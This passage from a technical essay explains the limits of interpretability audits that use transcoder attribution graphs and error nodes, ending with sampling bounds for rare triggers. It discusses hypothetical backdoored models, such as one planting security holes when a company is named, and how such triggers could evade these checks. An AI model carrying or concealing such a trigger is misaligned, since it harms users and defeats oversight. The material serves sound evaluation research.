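This happens because a feature's contribution moves between the error and the feature when its score crosses the cutoff. Suppose a feature needs a score of 1.5 to become active, and an intervention raises its score from 1.49 to 1.51. Before the intervention, the error includes its contribution of about 1.49. Afterwards, the feature contributes 1.51 and the error shrinks by about 1.49, so the activation changes by only 0.02. A researcher who switches on the feature but keeps the old error counts the contribution twice and predicts a change of 1.51, which is about 75 times too large.

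This complicates the idea that error nodes represent a separate part of the model's computation, because some of what they contain on one prompt may belong to a labelled feature on a nearly identical prompt. The effect was much smaller in an autoencoder whose features grow smoothly from zero, where features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change. JumpReLU transcoders can produce similar jumps because they have thresholds, but Li measured only TopK and ReLU autoencoders.

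A researcher can avoid the problem by intervening in the original model and letting it recompute everything afterwards. The same applies to gradient estimates that span several layers. When Li predicted effects across two layers through the features in between, the relative error was 0.884 for the ordinary graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Following the whole residual stream, including the error terms, reduced the relative error to 0.053.

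### What can go wrong with an intervention

Removing an error may damage a model's performance because the resulting activation is unlike any the model normally processes. In that case, a large effect would be weak evidence of what the error contained. Mean ablation and patching partly avoid this problem because they substitute an average of error vectors from real text or an error vector from another prompt. But combining an error from one prompt with features from another may also produce an unnatural activation. Comparing the results with those for random vectors of the same length, as in Gurnee's substitution test, helps show whether the error's particular content matters.

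In Gemma-2-2B, intuition did not reliably predict whether zero or mean ablation of the errors would disrupt the model less. Kutsyk and colleagues expected zero ablation to be more disruptive, and it was when they restored no features. But when they restored features from layer 18 onward, the model performed better with the errors set to zero than with the errors set to their mean. An evaluator should therefore report more than one kind of ablation.

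Models can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. If later layers make up for a removed error term, the output may barely change even though the term was contributing to it. Kutsyk and colleagues mention this as a reason for caution about the late error nodes whose removal had little effect. One way to check is to hold the later layers at their recorded values and measure the error term's direct effect on the output. If the direct effect is large and the overall effect is small, the later layers are probably compensating.

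Redundancy causes a similar problem without any repair. If two mechanisms can each produce an output, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues often observed mechanisms working in parallel and warn that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary. For an absence claim, an unchanged output after the errors are removed shows that the features can produce that output alone, but not that they did so in the original run. The evaluator should build and read a second graph with the errors removed, in case a feature became active to take their place.

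Joint ablation can detect redundancy, but it has too many combinations to test them all. For one token position in a model with 26 layers, there are 2²⁶ possible sets of error nodes to remove, or about 67 million. Testing only runs of adjacent layers reduces this to a manageable 351, but misses mechanisms in layers that are far apart.

An evaluator could search for a small set of error nodes whose removal changes a harmful output. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method they could adapt, which learns which features to keep. The paper reports that this method finds better circuits than choosing features by attribution patching or integrated gradients. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

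Removing many nodes at once can also hide effects that cancel. If one error node raises a metric by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the metric unchanged. Error nodes do have opposite effects in practice, as in Gemma-2-2B, where the one in layer 24 worked against the others on the agreement task. A comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that in a large graph, researchers can get almost any result they want by choosing nodes whose effects cancel. It recommends ablating nodes at random instead of removing the whole set. In the example, ablating each node with a probability of one half would remove exactly one of the two in half of the trials, which would expose its effect.

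Finally, every result depends on the metric. If an intervention lowers the logits of "is" and "are" equally, the difference between them stays the same, even if a third token becomes the most likely. An evaluator concerned about a known harmful output should measure its probability and use KL divergence to look for unexpected changes. For a security hole that takes many tokens to write, the evaluator would need to remove the errors throughout generation and inspect the finished code.

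### Comparing norms, attribution and interventions

Interventions are the most direct of these tests, and for a short list of nodes they often take little compute. In Li's timings on one graphics processor, calculating the exact effects of 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, while building the margin graph and predicting those effects took 10.3. Those timings cover a single layer of a very small model. The compute needed grows mainly with the number of combinations an evaluator wants to rule out, so it makes sense to use norms to find badly reconstructed prompts, attribution to rank the error nodes on them, and interventions to test the highest-ranked nodes along with some random sets.

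| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm (reconstruction error) | The length of the error relative to the activation | The error's direction, and whether later layers use it | One run of the model and the dictionary on each text |
| Attribution (error influence, attribution patching) | The estimated effect of each error node on a chosen output, for small changes | Jumps at thresholds and many joint effects; in attribution graphs, also changes in attention | Two forward passes and one backward pass for attribution patching; one backward pass per target node for a full graph |
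| Intervention (ablation, patching) | The actual change in a chosen metric when the researcher replaces the error | Redundant mechanisms, effects that later layers repair, changes outside the metric and combinations not tried | One run for each combination of nodes on each prompt |

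## Unexplained computation that the error scores do not count

Removing the error term shows whether the features are enough to produce an output, but not whether an evaluator understands those features or whether the graph includes every part of the model that mattered. Even a graph with an error influence of zero can miss a harmful mechanism, because the scores measure only what the chosen units fail to reconstruct.

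### Graphs with no reconstruction error

An evaluator can get rid of error nodes altogether by using the model's own neurons as the units. Each neuron $i$ in an MLP layer has an activation $h_i$ and a fixed vector $d_i$ that it writes to the residual stream. Apart from a constant in some models, the layer's output is exactly

$$y = \sum_i h_i\,d_i$$

so there is nothing left over. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that full MLPs have a replacement score of 1.0. A model that plants security holes would get the same score.

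Such a graph is hard to read because so many neurons are active. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski study most closely, nearly all 10,240 neurons are at least slightly active on every token, whereas the transcoders they trained for that layer mostly allow 64 active features. Researchers who trace neurons therefore keep only those that matter most to an output and don't examine the rest.

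In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B needs surprisingly few MLP neurons for the subject-verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when they mean-ablated all but about 200 neurons, and lost nearly all of it when they ablated those 200 instead. Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features, and they needed no error nodes. Neurons had looked worse in earlier work partly because researchers had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as units, which required circuits about 100 times as large. But the test ablated only MLP neurons, so the 200 neurons don't explain what attention contributed.

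Researchers disagree somewhat about whether transcoders are better units than neurons. After discarding the weaker neuron activations, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on every metric. Shabalin and Piotrowski got mixed results. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the strongest neurons, but another common type of transcoder did not. After the researchers trained a linear correction to the output, the strongest neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a much higher reconstruction error. This comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve predictions.

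Error influence therefore depends on the graph's units as well as on the model. Switching from features to neurons can lower it to zero, but neurons are harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones are less consistent. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons in one layer, each with several meanings. The transcoder had features specific to red, which combined two to four neurons. A harmful step could likewise be spread over neurons that each look harmless.

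Automatic labels for neurons are still imprecise. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the neurons in a graph by their inputs and effects, then has a language model describe each group. A second language model tests each description by using it to predict which tokens drive the group and which outputs the group promotes. On prompts about state capitals, these predictions had an average correlation with the real values of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs. A correlation of 0.77 accounts for only about 60% of the variance. One group that promoted "Austin" scored 0.44 on inputs. By default, the system also drops any neuron that contributes less than 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. It did find groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that elicited harmful medical advice, but showing that a computation is present doesn't require complete labels.

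### Why attention looked where it did

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so the computation that produced a pattern has no node of its own and cannot add to the error influence. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and traced its answer, "B". The graph showed information moving from the tokens around option B to the answer. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step acted by directing attention to option B. The researchers later found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

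A harmful mechanism could work in the same way. Suppose a coding model copies an insecure function from an earlier file only when the user works for a particular company. If the company's name affects only which tokens the model attends to, the graph will show the model copying the function but no path from the name. An evaluator would probably mistake this for ordinary copying.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to address this. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying the residual stream at the position doing the looking, $x_q$, with the one at the position it may look at, $x_k$. If sparse autoencoders have broken both into features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

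$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,f_i^{\top} W_{QK} f_j + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights, $i$ runs over the features at the first position and $j$ over those at the second. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. Errors matter more here than in a sum, because they can enter on either side. If features supplied 90% of the relevant signal at each position, pairs of features would supply only 81% of the score.

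The researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. There are too many routes to list between transcoder features several layers apart. With ten heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, five layers give 11⁵ routes, or about 161,000. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. They also tried two ways of representing attention's output with learned features, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. Error influence in an ordinary graph may therefore be low partly because the graph leaves attention unexplained.

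With the new method, the researchers could explain much more of the multiple-choice answer. The attention heads that moved "B" to the answer attended to "correct answer" features, especially when other features indicated a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But when the researchers tried to find out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

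In another example, Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, broadly similar features on the word "banana" feed the features that determine the answer. The answers differ because different heads carry the information. One set of heads responds when the colour fits the fruit and another when it doesn't, and scaling the output of a single head was enough to flip the answer. The original graphs would have shown the banana features as an input to both answers, but not why they differed.

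The method explains attention scores better than attention patterns. A softmax function turns the scores into the pattern, a set of weights that sum to 1, so a head may attend to one position because something lowered its score for another. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these inhibitory effects but have to find the important ones by hand.

Other researchers replace attention layers with a sparse approximation, much as transcoders replace MLPs. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, uses many very simple heads, only a few of which are active at each position. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer language model. The resulting graph recovers induction, in which a model continues a repeated phrase by finding what followed it before. The paper reports no more interesting behaviour and attributes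 this to the model's limited abilities. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied the same combination to Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger model in a narrow domain. They could trace a candidate move through features for threats and defended squares, and could see which squares each attention feature drew its information from.

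These methods let evaluators partly inspect attention computation they could not see before. They also introduce approximations with their own errors, and the published examples are still case studies.

### Features that stay inactive

Sometimes it matters that a feature did not become active. In Haiku, features for known people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. When the model makes up an answer, whatever suppressed the "can't answer" features is part of the explanation. By default, the graph includes only active features, so the suppressed ones do not appear in it.

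Suppose a refusal feature has a threshold of 1. A dangerous request adds 4 to its input, and an unusual phrase in the prompt subtracts 3.5. The total of 0.5 is below the threshold, so the feature's activation is zero and it has no edges to the output. If the phrase's only effect was to suppress the refusal, it may have no measurable influence in the graph. The suppression can therefore be missing from the graph without raising the error influence, even if the transcoder represents every step perfectly.

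Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features in Haiku by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". This works well when an evaluator already suspects what is missing. For a more open-ended search, they suggest looking for features that would become active after a single ablation. This search would find the feature in the refusal example, but it would miss the feature if two phrases each subtracted 3.5, because removing either one would leave a total of only 0.5.

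Examining the transcoder's weights, which apply to all prompts, doesn't easily solve the problem. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, and these weights seem to be interference. But an evaluator who ignored all such pairs would also miss the connections they need to find, where one feature reliably suppresses another, because those features are never active together either.

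### Labels that are broader than the features

A feature's label can mislead even when the feature is active and has a node. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none. Many features looked as if they meant "say 'during'", but each responded to something narrower. Features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew, so larger dictionaries, which reduce reconstruction error, may also make short labels less accurate.

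In chess, this gap is measurable because a program can check whether a label fits a position. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each selected feature. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square the model most expects to move to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
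| Square the model most expects to move from | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

When the "move from" feature is active on a square, that square usually fits its label, but the feature is inactive on more than 98% of the squares that fit. Something else must determine when it becomes active, and the label doesn't indicate what. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules that are coarser than the features. For the checkmate feature, a third of the activations also fall outside the rule.

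A feature labelled "database code" might be active only in database code for one customer, and an evaluator who saw it in a graph would have no reason to investigate. Labels based on nearby text can also miss a distant cause. *ADAG* reports that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### The same activations from a different mechanism

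A transcoder may also reproduce an MLP's outputs through a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have learned a fundamentally different function. Transcoders have many more units than the layers they replace, so they can represent computations that the original layer cannot.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an extreme example in which someone invents a separate set of weights for every training prompt, each chosen to give the model's exact output on that prompt. The error would be zero on all of those prompts, but the collection would be a lookup table of answers that could be built without looking inside the model. Real transcoders reuse their features across prompts and must match every layer, which makes such a lookup table less likely but doesn't guarantee the right mechanism.

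Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same change to the activation at one token position in the 18-layer model and its local replacement model, then comparing how the change spread through later layers. Some changes were along a random direction and others along a direction associated with a feature. Both models kept their attention patterns fixed. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

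A cosine similarity of 0.8 means that the two changes point about 37 degrees apart. That angle alone would produce a squared error of at least 0.36, so most of the error one layer later seems to come from direction. Over more layers, the directions gradually drifted further apart and the sizes diverged much more. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the local replacement model does not recompute normalisation. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error but did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, so reducing the error term did not make the replacement model respond more like the original.

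The researchers' interventions on individual mechanisms were more successful, but some of those tests were easy to pass. If a graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B when attention is frozen, because the graph and the experiment use the same linear weights. The experiment becomes informative when it checks whether the effect continues from B to later features and the output. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so the researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their original values. They think this may be because their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely.

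Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original MLPs. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output for a tiny change in each input. Two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes there. For example, $x$ and $x^2$ both equal 1 at $x = 1$, but their slopes are 1 and 2. For the Gemma 3 4B layer, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, each treated as one long list of numbers, was only about 0.3.

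Nearly all of that agreement came from features that copy single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski identify these "neuron features" by comparing the directions each feature reads from and writes to with those of each neuron. In later layers of many of the 13 open transcoders they tested, neuron features made up at least about half of all feature activations. Neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, while all the other features together had an agreement score of only about 0.05.

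The other features were also less reproducible. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second training run, and these accounted for 13.7% of activations. Roughly half of the matched features were neuron features. Delisle and Tan found similar instability among the most important features of their autoencoders.

These results don't prove that the remaining features are meaningless. The Jacobian covers only tiny changes and weights every input direction equally, including ones the model rarely uses. Some mismatch is also expected when 64 features replace thousands of weakly active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the features predict the effects of interventions, and most of their evidence comes from per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, they found that the features that wrote most strongly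 to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons least. If those connections to later layers are unfaithful, that is another reason to be cautious about the higher replacement scores of cross-layer transcoders.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt. A computational graph also specifies the function that connects them, so a person could use it to calculate the output for a different input. For example, if an input of 1 produces an edge of 2, the receiving node might double its input, or it might jump from 0 to 2 when its input passes 0.9. With an input of 0.8, the first node would output 1.6 and the second would output 0.

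*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes this distinction about its own graphs. Its method splits a model's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, which avoids the problem of a replacement with a different architecture. The paper still calls its explanations incomplete, because nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

One of its examples is an attention head with a saturated softmax, meaning that nearly all of the weight is on one position. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with scores of 10 and 0, and a single earlier node supplies all of the 10. The first position gets a weight of 0.99995. The softmax curve is almost flat there, so a gradient-based estimate predicts that removing the node will lower the weight by about 0.0005. Removing it actually makes the scores equal and lowers the weight to 0.5, a change about 1,100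 times as large. A graph with frozen attention would predict no change in the weight.

The paper also tested whether components that seem unimportant on a given input really are. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the researchers trained the components so that any combination of unimportant ones could be removed with little effect, then searched for the most damaging combination. The search found one that changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after about 20 steps, and one that changed them by 40.2 after 320 steps. The damage may come from small amounts of interference that would never matter in ordinary use, and the researchers do not consider complete robustness necessary. But the results show that a set of components can have little effect on one run and still change the output drastically when some of them are removed.

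## From the prompts examined to prompts never tried

All the scores and experiments so far come from prompts a researcher has already run. A safety decision also has to cover the prompts a model will receive in use, almost all of which will be new. The third premise of the inference is that the error term stays small on these prompts too. How well the evidence supports this premise depends mainly on how the researcher chose the test prompts.

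### The prompts behind the published averages

Ameisen and colleagues averaged their graph scores over 260 short passages from the Pile, an open collection of training text, with books removed. They kept the set small because graphs take a lot of computation. The examples they list include patents, film dialogue and a passage about paying students to work in a lab. For each passage they traced one next token, which they describe as random but nontrivial. In the related test of the replacement model, they used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and they seem to have chosen tokens for the graph scores the same way.

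This is a sensible way to compare transcoders, since very easy tokens would reveal little, but it leaves out every token on which the model was wrong or nearly certain. The 18-layer model was also trained only to predict text, so its averages don't cover how an assistant answers or refuses a request. And even if the average error influence over 260 prompts were 5%, it could be 100% on 13 of them.

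The scrambled malware request shows how badly the method can do on a single unusual prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku must have understood enough of the request to refuse it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes.

Information that the request was harmful therefore probably reached the refusal features through computation that the transcoder missed. Here the missed computation helped the model refuse, but a harmful response to a strange prompt could be just as hard to trace.

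### Why unusual prompts raise the error

Training reduces a transcoder's average error over a sample of text, so common concepts affect it most. The largest Haiku transcoder was trained on about 16 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs on one token in a billion would appear about 16 times, and a feature for it would hardly change the average. If a prompt depends on that concept, the concept's contribution ends up in the error. If the transcoder has learned a different function from the original MLP, the difference may show up as error only on inputs unlike its training text.

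Engineers use the same effect to detect anomalies. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes methods that train a model to reconstruct normal data and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the input is abnormal. Related methods assume that a normal input can be reconstructed accurately from a few basic components, while an abnormal one needs many.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for both signs in language models. They combined them into an energy score for an activation $x$ that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs as $\hat{x}$:

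$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training set, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often it is active in training. The first term rises when the reconstruction is poor, and the second rises when rare features are active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on one in 1,000 training examples adds 6.9 times its activation to the score, while a feature active on one in 10 adds 2.2 times its activation.

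Researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on simple, typo-free stories, then added typos to control how unusual the inputs were. When every word had a typo, the model's sixth layer activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. With typos in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training text, so a score in the normal range could easily come from text unlike the training data.

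Small changes to the input can still greatly affect a model's performance. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words in multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%.

Suresh and colleagues also ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. They picked the 100 features most correlated with a jailbreak's success and counted how many were active on the prompt's final token. On average, 10.2 were active for successful jailbreaks and 5.3 for failed ones. Some gap was inevitable because they picked the features for their correlation with success, but the successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall.

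An evaluator who looks only at the error term could miss this second sign. If extra features absorb what is unusual about a prompt, error influence may stay low even though the model is processing an unfamiliar input. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for detecting unusual inputs in reinforcement learning, similarly warns that expressive autoencoders can sometimes reconstruct unusual inputs with low error, so reconstruction error is not a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

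High error on a prompt is therefore a warning that the graph explains little there. Low error on other prompts is much weaker evidence that the model has no harmful behaviour, because nobody may have tried the prompt that triggers it. That prompt may also have low error. For example, if a model plants security holes whenever a request mentions a well-known company, the transcoder probably already has features for that company.

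### The zero-event bound

Random sampling does support a precise claim about untried prompts. Suppose an evaluator chooses a cutoff for error influence, draws $n$ prompts at random from some source and finds that all of them fall below the cutoff. If a fraction $p$ of the source's prompts were above it, the probability of this result would be $(1 - p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the largest fraction that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

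$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 300 prompts sampled at random from a source has high error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of high-error prompts in that source is 0.99%. If the share were higher than that, the chance of finding none in 300 would be below 5%. For large samples of $n$ prompts, the limit is close to $3/n$.

| Prompts drawn, all with low error | Upper limit on the share with high error |
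|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The bound depends on how the evaluator samples prompts, but it requires no assumption about how the transcoder or the model works. The draws must be independent, so 300 variations on one template don't count as 300 independent prompts. The evaluator must also choose the cutoff before seeing the results, since almost any sample would pass a cutoff set just above its highest value. A single prompt above the cutoff raises the bound for a sample of 300 from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

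The limit applies only to prompts from the source that was sampled, and only to tokens chosen in the same way. Three hundred passages from the Pile support no conclusion about requests to a coding assistant. A reply of 500 tokens has 500 graphs, one for each token. An evaluator who traces one random token per reply has bounded the share of such tokens with high error, but the share of replies with at least one high-error token could be much larger.

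### Rare triggers

A limit of 1% is far too loose to rule out a rare behaviour. If one prompt in a million triggers a harmful behaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰ chance of including one, or about 0.03%. The sample would almost certainly look the same whether or not the behaviour existed. The evaluator would need about 3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger.

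Software could compute scores for that many prompts, though it would take a lot of computation. But the trigger might not raise the error, and then someone would have to read the graphs. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate of two hours per graph, so reading them all would take 6 million hours.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually have hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one billion queries a day, a trigger that appears in one query per million would occur about 1,000 times.

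They propose predicting rare failures from smaller samples by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's output shows the behaviour in question. A query that never produced a harmful answer in testing may still have a small probability of doing so, and these probabilities contain more information than a list of passes and failures. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

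$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose $Q$ is $10^{-8}$ for $n$ = 100 and $10^{-4}$ for $n$ = 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000.

One test of this forecasting method used queries asking Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The test used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

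An evaluator could try the same extrapolation on error influence, which is also continuous. However, the method works only if the worst cases are more extreme versions of cases in the sample. A model that behaves normally until it sees a particular phrase may have an elicitation probability near one on prompts with the phrase and near zero on all others. A sample without the phrase would show no trend toward the high probability. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they did not test the method on deployment queries that differ in kind from the evaluation queries.

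Their results also suggest that harmful behaviour can be rare without needing a trigger. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to each ordinary query, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one over 100,000 queries. Attribution graphs are poorly suited to finding such behaviour, because by default they trace only the most likely next tokens.

### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

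*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee for new text, based on prediction loss instead of error influence. As in the tests of added loss, the method replaces the activation at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. If the model still predicts text reasonably well, the reconstruction must have kept much of the information the model needs.

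They first run the autoencoder on a calibration set of 2.24 million tokens, keep the 64 strongest features at each position and collect every feature that appears into a pool. They then measure three quantities on separate text:

- the proxy risk $R(h)$, the average loss when the reconstruction uses only features from the pool
- the reconstruction loss gap $\epsilon$, the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and its loss with the unrestricted reconstruction
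- the support mismatch $\eta$, the share of samples that call for a feature outside the pool

If $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text from the same source, then

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The proof is short. The original loss can exceed the loss with the unrestricted reconstruction by at most the gap between them, which averages $\epsilon$. Restricting the features to the pool changes nothing unless a sample needs a missing feature, which happens with probability $\eta$ and changes the loss by at most $\Delta$.

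Ordinary loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's predictions equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, which has about 128,000 possible tokens, this keeps the loss between about 1 and 18 bits, so $\Delta$ is about 17. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.)

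When layer 30 of Llama-3-8B was replaced with its reconstruction, the proxy risk was 6.21 bits, the loss gap was 0.92 and the mismatch was 0.29%. With the mismatch multiplied by 17, the sum is 6.21 + 0.92 + 17 × 0.0029, or about 7.17 bits. These estimates come from 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, so the certificate includes a margin of 0.75 for sampling error, which brings the bound to 7.92 bits at 95% confidence.

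Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a predictor that gives every token the same probability. They obtained non-vacuous certificates for all three models they tested.

| Model and layer | Original loss | Loss with pool features | Certificate | Uniform predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
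| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 17.0 |

All values are in bits, and the certificates use 10,000 sequences. Measuring each model's loss directly gives a tighter bound, 5.5 bits for Llama. The researchers used the autoencoder instead to test whether its reconstruction preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support such a bound.

The researchers also tried a stricter certificate that holds for every possible pool of the same size at once. In Llama, layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 met this standard with enough text, but layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not meet either standard with any amount of text. At those four layers, the three measured terms alone added up to between 17.05 and 26.3 bits, more than the uniform predictor's 16.97 bits. This may be partly because the researchers limited the Llama autoencoders to 64 features per token, instead of the usual 192, to match the other models.

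A non-vacuous certificate is a low standard for safety purposes. Layer 20 of Llama met it with 450,000 sequences, even though using the reconstruction left the most likely next token unchanged only 36% of the time. At layer 30, the figure was 67%. Each test also replaced only one layer rather than every MLP.

Even a much tighter certificate would not rule out rare behaviour, because it limits only an average. If one sequence in a million contains a trigger that changes the loss by 20 bits, the average loss changes by 0.00002 bits. In this framework the effect would be even smaller, because smoothing caps the change at about 17 bits for Llama. The loss is also averaged over 32 tokens, so a trigger that affected only one of them would have 1/32 of the effect.

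With 10,000 sequences, the margin for sampling error on Llama's loss gap alone is 0.26 bits. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.00002 bits would take about 1.7 trillion sequences. Counting harmful outputs directly would need far fewer samples, since 3 million random prompts would probably include a one-in-a-million trigger. But the evaluator would then need to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared.

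Like the zero-event bound, the certificate covers only the kind of text it was tested on. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the pools from clean English but measured the other terms on text with 15% of its tokens randomly replaced, the certificates remained non-vacuous, but they became vacuous on sequences of only random tokens.

### Sampling from the feared situations

One remedy is to draw prompts from the situations in which the evaluator expects harm. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million overall but in one in 1,000 requests to edit code for a bank. A sample of 3,000 such requests would have about a 95% chance of including the trigger, while a sample from general traffic would need about 3 million prompts to have the same chance.

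The zero-event bound still applies when prompts are sampled from a narrower source. If 3,000 random banking requests all have low error influence, then at 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of banking requests have high error influence. If banking requests make up 0.1% of traffic, those high-error requests are at most about one in a million of all prompts. The sample provides no information about the other 99.9% of traffic, so the evaluator has to guess correctly which kinds of prompts are dangerous.

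The evaluator also needs realistic prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest using records of past queries or a small trial release, but note that users may find new uses for a model and attackers may adapt their queries to it. If the evaluator writes the prompts instead, the bound applies to prompts written that way, which may differ from real ones in a way that affects the model.

### Searching for bad cases

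An evaluator can also search for prompts that raise the error or produce harmful outputs. For example, a program could change a prompt step by step, keeping the changes that increase error influence. This can find prompts that random sampling would almost never produce.

A search for high error will probably find a lot of nonsense, since random strings of tokens are easy to make and hard to reconstruct. Requiring the prompts to read naturally would help, but it could exclude a trigger that looks like gibberish. Searching directly for harmful outputs doesn't depend on the error term, so it can find triggers that the transcoder reconstructs well. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can turn up cases too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss real ones by changing the wrong part of the input or by stopping at a prompt that is better than similar prompts but not the best overall.

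The zero-event bound does not apply to a failed search, because the prompts tried are not a random sample. Nor does a failed search cover the prompts it did not reach, as a worst-case bound over all inputs would. Its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to find a hidden behaviour if one existed, which researchers can estimate by running the same search on models with a known hidden behaviour.

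### Flagging high error during use

The third remedy is to postpone part of the test until the model is in use. Suresh and colleagues propose measuring how unusual an input is while the model processes it, before the model begins to respond. A developer could then withhold the answer or inspect the prompt more closely, without having to predict every trigger in advance.

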